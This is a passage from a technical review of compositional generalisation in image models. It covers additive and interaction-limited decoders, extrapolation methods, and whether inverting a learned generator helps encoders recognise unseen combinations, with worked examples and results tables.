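*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* examines what happens inside networks that receive exact x and y coordinates but still fail to draw a spot at combinations withheld from training. The image is a grid, usually 28 by 28, and training leaves out a square region in the middle or in one corner but still includes every x and every y. Some networks receive each coordinate as a row of 28 numbers with a small peak at the right place, and others receive it as a single number.

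Given the coordinates of a spot in the missing region, the networks typically drew several spots. These lined up with the requested column or row, as if training images that matched one coordinate had been overlaid. The output was roughly the sum of two images, one with the correct x averaged over the training values of y, and one with the correct y averaged over the training values of x.

Adding separate changes fails here as it did for the gapped bar. Suppose a network is trained on a two-by-two grid with spots in every cell except the top right. If it starts from the bottom-left image and adds the change for moving right and the change for moving up, it gets the following:

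| Cell | Result of adding | Correct image |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom left | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0 |

There is one spot in the right row and one in the right column, but none where they cross.

The study describes the same behaviour with a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two requests from the network's point of view. Let κₓ be 1 if the requests have the same x and 0 otherwise, and define κᵧ in the same way for y. The similarities between the images that the networks drew resembled

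K = κₓ + κᵧ − κₓκᵧ,

which is 1 if the requests share x or y or both. A training image therefore contributes to the answer if either coordinate matches. To draw the spot correctly, the network has to light the pixels where both match.

The researchers also looked at how the coordinates fared inside the network. At a given layer, let u be the change in the network's activity when x increases slightly, and v the change when y increases slightly. They measured separation as

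1 − |u·v| / (|u|² + |v|²).

This measure is 1 if the two changes are at right angles and falls to its minimum of 0.5 if they are identical. It declined gradually from layer to layer, and so did the accuracy of linear readouts of x and y. The layers also stretched some parts of the coordinate plane much more than others, especially in the missing region. The researchers conclude that the later layers mix the coordinates again, which undoes the separation at the input.

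It is less clear that this distortion causes the failure. In another experiment, a network learned to draw a handwritten 4 at every rotation except those between 160 and 200 degrees. For the missing rotations, it drew a blend of the 4s at 160 and 200 degrees, although its internal representations stayed smooth. Fully connected networks also failed on the spots much as convolutional ones did, yet they seemed to distort the missing region in the opposite direction. Superposition of training images appears in all these cases, so that part of the explanation is better supported.

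### What a sum can and cannot compute

The kernel theory of Lippl and Stachenfeld helps explain why adding goes wrong here. For a new combination of two familiar components, the sum of learned values that their model outputs is simply

f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂),

even though the model can memorise any answers at all for the combinations in training. It can therefore generalise only on tasks whose answers have this form. Reading a single factor is such a task, with the other factor contributing nothing. So is deciding which of two items ranks higher, because the answer can be the rank of one minus the rank of the other.

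Deciding whether two items belong to the same group is impossible for this model. Suppose A and B belong to one group and D and E to another, and a positive output means "same group". If none of the four pairs below appeared in training, then

f(A, B) + f(D, E) = f(A, E) + f(D, B),

because each side adds up the same four values. Both outputs on the left should be positive and both on the right negative, so no choice of values gets all four pairs right. Multiplication is also out of reach. The brightness of a pixel in the spot-drawing task is the product of how well it matches x and how well it matches y, so a model of this kind cannot draw the missing spots, however cleanly it receives the coordinates.

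When a task does have the right form, the model may still do it badly. Suppose it has to report position, coded as −1 for left and +1 for right, and has trained on small hearts on both sides and large hearts on the left only. How well it does on a large heart on the right again depends on S, the strength of single components in the representation (1/2 if it encodes no pairs). If images with nothing in common have zero similarity, the prediction is

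2S² / (1 − 2S²).

With S = 0.4 this is 0.47, which is on the correct side but less than half the correct value. If training had included only the small hearts, the prediction would have been 0.67, as in the earlier calculation for a single training size. Adding the large hearts on the left makes the reading worse because large size then indicates that the heart is on the left. With S = 1/2, both predictions would be exactly 1.

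Even when the inputs are separate, S falls below 1/2 because the nonlinear layers that follow start to encode combinations of them. Lippl and Stachenfeld proved that in a random ReLU network, S approaches zero as the number of layers grows, and the network becomes a lookup table for whole combinations. When they trained convolutional networks to add two hidden values, generalisation also got worse as the number of fully connected layers increased.

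The near-perfect scores in Schott and colleagues' test are consistent with this. Their readout was trained on thousands of combinations, and the theory predicts less shrinkage as the variety of combinations grows. The readout also received values as ordered numbers, whereas the theory treats each value as an unrelated category.

Lippl and Stachenfeld tested whether the theory applies to learned representations by fitting readouts for several tasks to 1,800 models trained on dSprites, covering six disentanglement methods. Averaged over many randomly drawn versions of each task, sums described the outputs fairly well, and none of the models learned to group items systematically. But S did not predict how large the errors would be, probably because the theory assumes that the similarity of two images depends only on which components they share. In these models, shared components accounted for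 only about 10 to 50 per cent of the variation in similarity.

The limit on grouping also disappears if the network can change its features during training. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained ReLU networks from very small initial weights, which encourages such changes, and the networks generalised on the grouping task. Individual units learned to respond alike to all the items in a group. A convolutional network given pictures of two handwritten digits failed when the digits were on top of each other, but did better the further apart they were.

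### Drawing each coordinate as a stripe

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* reports two remedies for the spot-drawing failure, and both work by getting the network to represent each coordinate as a stripe across the image. A vertical stripe marks x and a horizontal one marks y. If both stripes have brightness 1, their sum is 2 where they cross and at most 1 everywhere else. A ReLU unit that subtracts 1 then leaves only the crossing lit. With c for the vertical stripe and r for the horizontal one, each equal to 0 or 1,

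max(0, c + r − 1) = c × r,

so an addition followed by a threshold does the multiplication that a sum alone cannot.

One remedy changes the network so that each value of x and each value of y has its own learned array, the size of an image. Penalties during training push these arrays towards simple patterns that vary little along their length. The arrays became striped, and the network could then draw spots in the missing region, even when that region was a corner. Without the penalties, the same architecture had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on new ones. The penalty on variation accounted for most of the improvement on new positions but raised the error on familiar ones. Combining it with a penalty on complexity gave the best overall result.

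The other remedy adds pictures of single stripes to the training data. A network trained on stripes alone drew crosses in the missing corner, and adding a small number of spots from elsewhere in the image made it keep only the centre of the cross. Adding stripes also reduced the amount of data needed. For an image N pixels wide, the number of training images needed for 90 per cent accuracy grew roughly as N³ with spots alone, but only in proportion to N with stripes included. About 2N stripes and 7N spots were enough, or 252 images for N = 28.

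The stripes make the task easier because they run through the missing region and light pixels that would otherwise stay dark throughout training. The factors in this task are also pixel coordinates, so there is an obvious way to draw each one on its own. Shape has no such picture, because a square can't be drawn without giving it a position. The researchers do not claim that their remedies will work in every case, and they leave the standard disentanglement datasets to future work.

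## What must be assumed before generalisation can be guaranteed?

Suppose two drawing programs produce identical images for every combination of size and position in the training set, which leaves out large hearts on the right. For that missing combination, one program draws the heart upright and the other draws it upside down. A learner that matches every training image perfectly still cannot identify which program made them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues showed that images alone do not determine the factors, but this is a different problem because it remains even if every training image is labelled with its true factor values.

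Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026), in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, state the condition that removes it. Let F be the set of generators under consideration, and let h stand for the harmless ambiguities, which are reordering the slots and re-encoding each slot separately. For any two generators f and f′ in F, the condition is:

if f(h(z)) = f′(z) for all training values z, then f(h(z)) = f′(z) for all new combinations as well.

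The set of all smooth, invertible generators is far too large to meet this condition, so any guarantee needs assumptions that rule most of them out. Many disentanglement theorems make assumptions about how often factor values occur, or about pairs of images. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interaction Asymmetry* that such assumptions cannot guarantee composition, because they do not restrict what the generator does with combinations that never occur in training.

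### Adding up separate contributions

The simplest restriction is that the image is a sum of one contribution from each factor:

g(a, b) = g₁(a) + g₂(b).

Suppose training includes every combination of the values 1 and 2 except g(2, 2). Adding g(2, 1) and g(1, 2) gives g₁(2) + g₂(1) + g₁(1) + g₂(2). The first and last terms make up the missing image, and the middle two make up g(1, 1). Therefore

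g(2, 2) = g(2, 1) + g(1, 2) − g(1, 1).

With images of two pixels, let g(1, 1) = (10, 20), g(2, 1) = (13, 24) and g(1, 2) = (11, 29). The missing image is then

(13, 24) + (11, 29) − (10, 20) = (14, 33).

Raising a from 1 to 2 adds (3, 4) to the image whatever b is, and raising b adds (1, 9) whatever a is. The learner does not need to recover g₁ and g₂, and it couldn't, since adding (5, 5) to every value of g₁ and subtracting it from every value of g₂ leaves all the images unchanged.

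If dSprites had an additive generator, 109 images would determine the whole dataset: one base image and one more for each further factor value. However, the images must be linked through shared factor values. Suppose the only training images on the three-by-three grid are small hearts on the left, medium hearts in the centre and large hearts on the right. No two of these share a size or a position, so we can't tell how much of the difference between them comes from size, and the other six images remain undetermined.

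Additivity fails when one object hides another. For example, a pixel on a black background has a brightness of 5 when a grey ball covers it (a = 2) and 9 when a white ball covers it (b = 2), and the white ball passes in front of the grey one. The pixel's brightnesses in the three training images are 0, 5 and 9, so the formula predicts 14 for the fourth image, where both balls cover the pixel. The correct value is 9 because the white ball hides the grey one, but the sum still includes the grey ball's contribution.

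### Additive decoders

The derivation above uses labelled factor values, but Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* that unlabelled images can be enough. They assume that the true generator and the decoder are smooth, invertible and additive over blocks of factors, for example one block per object. The representation must have as many coordinates as there are true factors. The factors may depend on one another, and their training values may fill a region of almost any shape, as long as it is connected and has some thickness in every direction.

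The generator must also be sufficiently nonlinear. The earlier mixed coordinates, a = (s + p)/√2 and b = (s − p)/√2, show why. If every pixel were a linear function of size s and position p, it would also be a linear function of a and b, so an additive decoder could use either description. A pixel that depends on s² can separate them, because

s² = (a² + 2ab + b²)/2,

and the product ab is not additive in a and b. But a pixel with brightness s² + p² is no help, since this equals a² + b². The formal condition therefore requires the first and second derivatives of the image, taken across all the pixels, to be linearly independent.

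Under these assumptions, a model that reconstructs the training images perfectly recovers the true blocks, up to reordering and an invertible change within each block. Its decoder is correct for every new combination of block values that each appeared in training. Lachapelle and colleagues call this Cartesian-product extrapolation, though in the terms used here it is composition.

They tested it on images of two coloured balls that moved only up and down. The training set excluded every image with both balls in the upper half. The table gives averages over ten runs. The matching score is the rank correlation, in per cent, between the learned coordinates and the true heights.

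| Measure | Additive decoder | Ordinary decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, familiar combinations | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Reconstruction error, missing combinations | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Matching score, familiar combinations | 91.5 | 70.6 |
| Matching score, missing combinations | 89.5 | 73.7 |

The most telling result comes from a single run, in which the best ordinary decoder separated the two heights almost perfectly, with a matching score of 99.9, but still drew the missing combinations badly. This is expected if separating the factors on the training images does not restrict how the decoder behaves outside them.

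The experiment is an easy case for additivity because neither ball ever hid the other. In the first dataset the balls stayed in separate columns, and in the second, where they also moved sideways, the researchers discarded every image with an overlap. The theory also seems stricter than necessary. When the training region was in two disconnected pieces, the matching score fell to 69.5, but the typical model could still generate images with both balls high up.

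### A known rule for combining objects

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, allow objects to overlap, provided that the learner knows the rule for combining them. Their generator has the form

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)).

Each component function φ draws one object on its own canvas, and the composition function C merges the canvases. In the example of the two balls, C sets the brightness of any pixel where the balls overlap to that of the front ball. The learner finds a brightness of 5 for the grey ball and 9 for the white one from separate images. It then applies C and correctly gets 9 for the pixel where they overlap, because the white ball is in front.

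The theorem requires labelled factor values and a training set in which every value of each component occurs and each object appears with enough different other objects that every one of its pixels is visible at least once. A model with the correct C that fits the training images perfectly is then also correct on all new combinations. The proof uses the known C to derive changes in each object's canvas from changes in the full image, then adds up these changes from a known starting point.

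The experiments used images of two sprites, each with its own horizontal position, vertical position, shape, size and colour. In the main test, one sprite stayed nearly fixed while the other varied. The single network below turns all ten of these values into an image at once, whereas the compositional model draws each sprite separately.

| Training images | Model | R², familiar region | R², all combinations |
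|---|---|---|---|
| random combinations | single network | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| one sprite varies at a time | single network | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| one sprite varies at a time | compositional | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| the same, with some positions missing | compositional | 0.954 | 0.895 |

In the last row, one sprite never appeared in about a third of the horizontal positions. The overall score fell only slightly, but an error map showed that the model failed exactly where positions were missing. In another test, the two sprites were always so similar that parts of the one behind never became visible, and R² over all combinations fell to 0.589. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A version with transparency violated the visibility condition and still scored 0.979.

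The components here are whole objects, which limits how far the theorem applies to the failures on dSprites. Each value of a component specifies all five properties of an object, so training has to include squares on the right before the theorem covers scenes that contain them. Lachapelle and colleagues' theorem has the same limit within each block. The theorem would cover a missing pairing of shape and position if one made them separate components and supplied the rule that combines them, such as "draw the shape, then move it to the position". But the model would then be given the mechanism of position instead of learning it.

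Slot models may recombine properties within an object even without a guarantee. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) tested vision encoders on questions about rendered scenes with combinations of object properties not seen in training. Encoders with a separate slot for each object did better on the harder splits. Ordinary encoders did better only on the easier splits, and only with large and varied training sets.

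### Allowing limited interactions

*Interaction Asymmetry* gives conditions under which composition works even when factors interact and the learner does not know the rule in advance. It classifies interactions between slots by order.

- At order 0, the slots affect different pixels, like the floor and wall colours of Shapes3D.
- At order 1, they may affect the same pixels, but their effects add up.
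- At order 2, one slot may change how strongly another affects a pixel, though only at a constant rate.

For n of at least 1, a generator with interactions of order n or lower has the form

f(z) = Σ fₖ(zₖ) + Σ c_α z^α.

The first sum contains an arbitrary smooth function for each slot. The second contains products of coordinates from different slots, with at most n coordinates multiplied together. When n = 1, the second sum disappears and the generator is additive.

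The single-pixel example below shows how a learner can handle a product term. The pixel's brightness is a² + 5b + 3ab, but the learner isn't given this formula.

| | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 9 | 17 | 25 |
| a = 2 | 15 | 26 | 37 |
| a = 3 | 23 | 37 | missing |

The additive formula predicts 37 + 37 − 26 = 48. In the top left corner, the same formula gives 15 + 17 − 9 = 23, which is 3 too low because the actual value is 26. If the interaction is a product, the error is the same wherever both factors rise by one step, so the missing value is 48 + 3 = 51, which is correct. In the additive case, the learner needs only three images to predict a fourth, but here it also needs other combinations to measure the interaction.

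Brady and colleagues proved in 2024 that if the generator and the decoder both have interactions of order n or lower everywhere, and the decoder separates the slots on the training data, the decoder is correct on new combinations. Their proof covers n = 0, 1 and 2, and they conjecture that the result holds for higher orders. A second theorem gives conditions under which the decoder will separate the slots. The main condition is that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. For example, the front and back of a car have to move together, but the car can move without changing the street.

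The polynomial form limits how slots can interact. How much one slot changes the effect of another is a polynomial in the coordinates, and a polynomial that is zero throughout some region is zero everywhere. So if two objects don't affect each other when they are far apart, they can't affect each other when they overlap either. This rules out occlusion and most shadows, so the theorem covers a dimmer switch that alters the whole scene more naturally than one ball passing in front of another.

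The experiments in *Interaction Asymmetry* tested the separation of objects, not composition. Brady and colleagues trained a transformer autoencoder with the usual VAE penalty on the information in the representation and a second penalty that discouraged the decoder from using several slots for the same pixel. The table shows how far each pixel depended on a single slot, averaged over three runs, with 100 meaning complete separation.

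| Penalties | Flat sprites | Rendered 3D objects |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 57.0 | 54.8 |
| interaction only | 73.8 | 51.6 |
| VAE only | 92.8 | 80.3 |
| both | 95.0 | 83.8 |

Most of the gain came from the VAE penalty, so the experiment only weakly supports penalising interactions directly. Brady and colleagues found that the VAE penalty can itself reduce interactions, which may explain the result. Both penalties act only on training images, but the composition theorem requires the restriction to hold outside them too. In their 2026 paper, they argue that such a restriction is much easier to impose on a decoder than on an encoder.

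Other recent work changes what the learner observes. *Intervening to Learn and Compose Causally Disentangled Representations* (Markham, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) assumes training data with separate interventions on each concept, such as setting the colour while the other concepts vary as usual. If the concepts are also linear functions of a network's internal representation, up to noise, these interventions identify them. The theorem does not cover whether images that combine several interventions are correct. The researchers tested this by comparing generated images with withheld ones, and found that their models could produce new combinations on both simulated and real data. *SEDGE* (2026) sets out structural assumptions for generating data that match new combinations of specifications.

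*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) requires very few combinations of input values. Its training data can lie along one axis for each input, and its method identifies the interactions from differences in how random noise enters them. The axes together must still cover every value of every input.

### Why the guarantees stop at the edge of the range

In the additive model, a new value a = 3 gives the image g₁(3) + g₂(b), but g₁(3) does not appear in any training image, so it could be anything. A single example would determine it, because g(3, 1) determines g(3, b) for every familiar b, but an extrapolation test withholds all such examples. Polynomial interactions don't help, since the function for each slot is still arbitrary. For the same reason, Wiedemer and colleagues require every component value to occur in training, and their theory doesn't cover interpolation or extrapolation.

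Additivity doesn't guarantee partial modularity either. In the two-pixel example, raising b from 1 to 2 adds (1, 9) to the image. Suppose a takes an unseen value and the image is (17, 35). Then b may be 1, or b may be 2 and the same value of a would give (16, 26) if b were 1. The training images are consistent with both possibilities. If a had no effect on the second pixel, that pixel would be 20 when b = 1 and 29 when b = 2, and the learner could read b correctly for any value of a. A guarantee for the unshifted factor therefore needs an assumption beyond additivity, such as that the shifted factor has no effect on some pixels.

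### Assumptions that reach beyond the range

A method can predict what happens at an unseen value only if an equation connects that value to values seen in training. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) gives a general form of this requirement. Two models that agree on the observed conditions agree on an unseen condition exactly when certain equations that hold for the observed conditions also hold for the unseen one.

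Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, get them from a linear effect and unlimited noise. An action A, such as the setting of a dial, influences hidden factors Z, which determine both the observed data X and an outcome Y:

Z = M₀A + V, X = g₀(Z), Y = ℓ(Z) + U.

M₀ is an unknown matrix, and V and U are noise that does not depend on the action. The functions g₀ and ℓ may be nonlinear. The aim is to predict the average outcome when someone sets the dial to a value a* outside its training range, which is

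E[ℓ(M₀a* + V)].

The method first trains an autoencoder whose representation must, on average, depend linearly on the action. Under some smoothness conditions, this recovers Z up to a linear map and a shift. Regressing the representation on the action then gives the action's effect, and the residual is the noise. Finally, the method estimates how the outcome depends on the representation, moves the representation to where the new action would put it, and averages over the noise.

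This works because V can take any value, so every value of the hidden factors Z can occur in training, even when the action later leaves its training range. In the factor benchmarks, by contrast, the withheld sizes never occur in training. The assumption can also be demanding in practice. Suppose Z = 2A + V, where training actions lie between 0 and 1 and V follows a standard normal distribution. An action of 3 gives an average Z of 6, but even at the highest training action, Z reaches 6 only about once in 30,000 observations.

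In simulations with 10,000 observations, Saengkyongam and colleagues trained on actions between −1 and 1 in each dimension and tested on actions between −3 and −1. With 2, 4 and 10 hidden factors, their method had far lower errors than a network that predicted the outcome directly from the action, and did about as well as a version that received the true factors. In a one-dimensional test, it extrapolated better when the training range was wider.

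If a representation recovers the factors up to a linear map, a linear readout fitted on part of the range stays correct on the rest. A linear map rules out the uneven stretching that can cause readout errors even when the representation is perfectly disentangled.

Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, turn extrapolation into composition. They write a test input as a training input, the anchor, plus a difference. After training on values from 0 to 10, the value 13 is new, but it equals 8 + 5. The model has seen the anchor 8, and it has seen a difference of 5 between other inputs, such as 2 and 7. Only the combination is new. The model then predicts

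h(x) = f(x − x′) · g(x′),

where x′ is the anchor, f and g are learned functions that output vectors of the same length, and the dot stands for the inner product.

Whether this works depends on the length of the vectors. Suppose training gives h(0) = 1 and h(1) = 2. With vectors of length one, the prediction for 2, using 1 as both the anchor and the difference, is

h(1) × h(1) / h(0) = 4.

This resembles the additive formula, with multiplication and division in place of addition and subtraction. It correctly gives 4 if h(x) = 2ˣ, but h(x) = x + 1 fits the same two points and gives 3. The second function needs vectors of length two, and these data are too few to determine the answer when vectors of that length are allowed. Choosing 4 over 3 therefore depends on assuming that short vectors suffice.

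The theorem also requires training to cover enough pairs of anchors and differences. It then bounds the test error by the training error times

κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴).

Here κ measures how thinly training covers the necessary pairs, M is the largest possible prediction, and σ measures how much the vectors vary in every direction. The definitions imply that κ is at least 3, so with M = σ = 1 the test error could be as much as 585 times the training error. A single step from an anchor also cannot go further beyond the training range than the width of that range.

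Netanyahu and colleagues applied the method to mathematical functions, 3D point clouds and simulated robots that had to reach goals outside the training region. *Compositional Conservatism* (2024) adapts it to reinforcement learning from recorded data. Reading an object's size from its image is harder, because the method needs a representation in which subtraction gives meaningful differences. Raw pixels don't provide this, because each step in a bar's growth lights up different pixels, so the difference is also new. Subtracting sizes would give a familiar difference, but an encoder that could supply the new bar's size would already have solved the problem.

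A known transformation of the image can provide the missing equation more directly. Suppose T enlarges an object by one step, and r is the model's reading of its size. Equivariance requires

r(T(x)) = r(x) + 1.

A model that satisfies this for every size cannot clamp. If the largest training heart has size 4, applying T twice produces a correctly labelled heart of size 6 that the model can train on.

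Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) develop this idea for new combinations in *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift*. They note that repeating one unit step produces every larger step, so a model may need only one transformation for a factor such as size. They also drop the requirement, found in some definitions of disentanglement, that every transformation be reversible. If sizes had to form a closed cycle, as angles do, enlarging the largest object would produce the smallest.

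Their method learns the transformations from pairs of training images, so a learned T may itself fail on hearts larger than any in training. Extrapolation needs a T that is known to be correct outside the training range. Ordinary image resizing is enough for a white heart on a black background. Raising the camera in MPI3D is harder because it reveals surfaces that the original photograph doesn't show, and no fixed operation on the pixels can supply them. Netanyahu and colleagues mention neural radiance fields (NeRF), which can draw a scene from new viewpoints because their design includes the physics of how images form.

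## Is it easier to invert a learned image generator than to learn an encoder directly?

Most of the guarantees above are about decoders, but reading a factor means going from the image to the factor values. One can train an encoder to do this directly, or learn a decoder and search for the factor values from which it produces the given image. Brady and colleagues (2026) argue that the second method, which they call generative, is the easier way to handle new combinations of familiar values. On rendered pictures of animals, it raised accuracy on new pairings of animal and background from at most 8 per cent to 83 per cent. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues first published the argument in 2025 as *Generation is Required for Data-Efficient Perception*, and the later version rephrases that title as a question.

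### Why a decoder is easier to restrict

The two-pixel generator from the additive example shows the difference. Raising a by one adds (3, 4) to the image, raising b by one adds (1, 9), and training leaves out only the image with a = b = 2, which should be (14, 33). Suppose a decoder adds the term

(a − 1)(b − 1)w,

where w is any pair of brightnesses other than (0, 0). The term is zero for all three training images, so the decoder fits them perfectly, but it draws the fourth one wrongly.

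The extra term makes the effect of a depend on b, so the decoder has a nonzero mixed second derivative, ∂²f/∂a∂b = w. In an additive generator this derivative is zero everywhere. One can impose this rule on a decoder by building it as a sum of separate networks, one per slot, or by penalising mixed derivatives between slots during training. Calculating the penalty requires the decoder and some factor values but no image, so one can also apply it at a = b = 2. Generators with higher-order interactions obey a similar rule with higher derivatives.

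An encoder can have the matching fault. Let A and B be the correct readings of a and b, and suppose the encoder's output for a is

A − (A − 1)(B − 1).

This is right on all three training images, but on the fourth it is 1 instead of 2. A rule against multiplying pixels together would exclude this encoder, but it would exclude some correct ones too. For example, the generator

x₁ = a − b², x₂ = b − a + b²

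is additive. Its inverse is b = x₁ + x₂ and a = x₁ + (x₁ + x₂)², which contains the product of x₁ and x₂.

The correct rule comes from the identity r(g(a, b)) = a, where r is the encoder's reading of a. Differentiating it once with respect to a and once with respect to b gives, for an additive generator,

uᵀHv = 0.

H is the matrix of second derivatives of r with respect to the pixels, u is the direction in which the image moves when a changes slightly, and v is the same for b. The encoder may be nonlinear in the pixels, but uᵀHv must be zero. For the faulty encoder, it is −1.

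Applying this rule to an image requires knowing u and v at that image. With two pixels and two factors, the encoder's slopes determine them. A real image has far more pixels than factors, so the possible images form a curved surface in the space of all pixel values, and u and v run along that surface. The training images determine the surface only near the training combinations. For a missing combination, u and v are unknown, so the penalty cannot be calculated.

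Brady and colleagues also prove that the encoder's derivatives with respect to the pixels are no help by themselves. For any second derivatives and almost any first derivatives at a single image, some generator of the permitted kind has an inverse with exactly those derivatives. This holds when the number of pixel values is at least the cube of the number of factor coordinates. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, enough for up to 53 coordinates.

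Designing the right restriction into the encoder's architecture also looks difficult. Consider a family of encoders in which the sum of any two members is also a member, as is true of linear readouts on fixed features. If the family contains the inverse of every additive generator, it contains

(x₁ − x₂², x₂) and (−x₁ − x₂², −x₂).

Their sum is (−2x₂², 0), which is not the inverse of any function. Further sums of this kind produce every polynomial, so the family can approximate any continuous function, including every incorrect encoder. The proof assumes that images have as many pixels as factors, and the version for larger images is weaker. The sum of two networks of a fixed size can also require a larger network, so the result is only suggestive for ordinary networks.

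An ordinary encoder may still generalise, since training may happen to find one that does. The asymmetry also depends on the theory's starting assumption that generators have a simple form, which leads to complicated inverses. If the inverses were assumed to be simple instead, encoders might be easier to restrict. The main reason to prefer the first assumption is a conjecture that Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf applied to generalisation in 2018. According to this conjecture, the rule from cause to effect is usually simpler than the rule from effect to cause, and the factors of an image are the causes of its pixels.

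### Search and replay

On training images an autoencoder's encoder already inverts the decoder, because the two learn together to reproduce the image. For new combinations, Brady and colleagues use two methods. The first is a search for the representation z that minimises

‖x − f(z)‖²,

where x is the new image and f is the decoder. The search starts from the encoder's guess and improves it by gradient descent. In the two-pixel example, the faulty encoder reads (14, 33) as a = 1 and b = 2. The decoder draws (11, 29) from these values, which is too dark. The search adjusts a and b until the drawing matches, which happens only at a = b = 2.

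In the experiments, the search also favoured representations that the readout could classify confidently, to keep the slots close to those the readout was trained on. The readout had learned from labels, so some of the benefit of search may come from this added objective rather than from inverting the decoder.

The second method, replay, corrects the encoder in advance. It shuffles slots between training images, uses the decoder to generate images from the new combinations, and trains the encoder to recover the slots from those images while the decoder stays fixed. In the example, the decoder would generate (14, 33) from a = b = 2, and the encoder would learn to recover those values from (14, 33). Replay needs no new photographs, but it can only recombine whole slots. If one slot holds both an animal and its texture, shuffling never produces a familiar animal in a new texture.

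Search is slower than replay. It took about 215 milliseconds per step for 32 images, so 750 steps work out to five seconds per image, or some 45 hours for a test set of 32,000. Replay took about 170 milliseconds per step for 15,000 steps, a one-off run of around 43 minutes.

Both methods fail if the decoder cannot draw new combinations. The decoders in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* drew several spots instead of one. Replay with such a decoder would train the encoder on pictures that the true generator never makes. More training may not fix this. In *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026), accuracy on unseen combinations levelled off during training, and giving the generator a more disentangled encoding of the request helped only slightly.

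Inversion also doesn't extend a factor's range. If a decoder can only draw bars up to three pixels long, its best matches for the five-pixel bar used earlier are again the three-pixel bars inside it. The search therefore returns a length of three and a centre within one pixel of the true one, so a model that inverts a decoder can also show partial modularity.

### Results on rendered animals

The test images come from *PUG* (2023), short for Photorealistic Unreal Graphics, a family of datasets made with a video-game engine. Brady and colleagues call their source PUG: Animals, but its contents match another dataset in the family, PUG: SPAR. Each picture shows one or two animals, from 32 kinds, on one of ten backgrounds. The animals look normal or are blue, red, grassy or stony.

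The encoders split each image into patches, process them with a vision transformer, and collect the results in three slots. A linear readout then predicts the animals and the background from the slots. The table gives the accuracy of encoders trained from scratch, without search or replay. All were almost perfect on combinations seen in training.

| New combination | Training images | Test images | Test accuracy, per cent |
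|---|---|---|---|
| animal and background | 11,520 | 32,000 | near 0 to 8 |
| animal and texture | 27,520 | 16,000 | 53 to 65 |
| animal and animal | 21,760 | 21,760 | 96 to 99.9 |

In the last row the two animals never overlap, so each affects its own pixels, as the floor and walls do in Shapes3D. Brady and colleagues attribute the high scores to this. Training also covers a different share of the dataset in each row, from 26 per cent in the first to 63 per cent in the second. Encoders did better on new pairs of animals than on new textures despite training on fewer images, so coverage can't be the whole explanation, but low coverage probably contributes to the collapse in the first row.

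Replay improved accuracy on new backgrounds for every vision transformer tested, and adding search improved it further. On new textures, where replay does not apply, search clearly improved accuracy with every model. Some of these autoencoders had also served as the encoders in the first comparison, so the benefit does not come from a different architecture or extra images.

Slots in the decoder seem to matter more than the explicit interaction penalty, even though the penalty is the part that comes from the theory. After replay, the decoder with restricted interactions reached 83.4 per cent accuracy on new backgrounds. A looser decoder, without the interaction penalty and with more mixing between patches, reached 78.5 per cent, though it still had the VAE penalty, which can itself reduce interactions. A convolutional decoder without slots started at about the same accuracy as the slot model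 but gained much less from search. Two classifiers with no decoder scored below 1 per cent.

Large-scale pretraining also helped. Encoders that started from DINOv2 or SigLIP2, which were pretrained on far larger datasets than ImageNet, did much better on new backgrounds than those that started from DINOv1 or I-JEPA, which were pretrained on ImageNet and generally did badly. These models also differ in architecture and training objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data. A large dataset may also contain many of the pairings that the test treats as new.

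*Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in brain scans. The researchers withheld some concepts from training and compared a model that predicts brain activity from an image with one that reconstructs the image from brain activity. On their main measure of how well objects could be recovered, the prediction model kept 87 per cent of its performance on the withheld concepts and the reconstruction model kept 22 per cent. They then used the prediction model's output to train a reconstruction model, much as replay does. They caution that the figures describe two particular systems and don't establish an advantage for either direction.

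### One score for three labels

An image counts as correct in these tests only if the model labels both animals and the background correctly. Texture is never scored. If the three labels were equally accurate and their errors independent, a score of 8 per cent would mean 43 per cent accuracy on each label, and a score of 83.4 per cent would mean 94 per cent. But a model that always got two labels right and got the third right 8 per cent of the time would also score 8 per cent.

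The size of the background split makes this second possibility worth taking seriously. Each scene has two places, which hold one of 32 animals or nothing, and comes in four versions. Leaving out empty scenes, that gives

10 × 4 × (33² − 1) = 43,520 images,

which is the size of the whole dataset. If each background appeared in training with only 16 of the animals, the same formula would give

10 × 4 × (17² − 1) = 11,520,

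which is exactly the number of training images. This is an inference from the counts, but if it is right, every background rules out half of the animals during training. An encoder that learned to rely on this would get at least one animal wrong in every test image. It would score zero even if it always recognised the background. In 64 per cent of the test images, the other animal would be one that it had already seen on that background.

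Brady and colleagues do not report accuracy for each label, so we cannot tell whether their models still recognised the background or the second animal. The closest evidence is an older experiment in *PUG*, which scored the animal alone. A ResNet-50 trained on 70 kinds of animal against 50 backgrounds recognised the animal in 80 per cent of images with one of 14 unseen backgrounds, compared with 1.4 per cent for guessing. Only the background was shifted, so an ordinary encoder showed a good deal of partial modularity without any decoder.

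Accuracy fell a lot when the network trained on 30 backgrounds instead of 50. More surprisingly, it also fell when training showed the withheld backgrounds with some of the animals. Those backgrounds were then familiar, but they had appeared only with those animals, so the network could learn to use the background to predict one of them. The same shortcut could explain the near-zero scores on new pairings of animal and background.

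### The case for learning encoders directly

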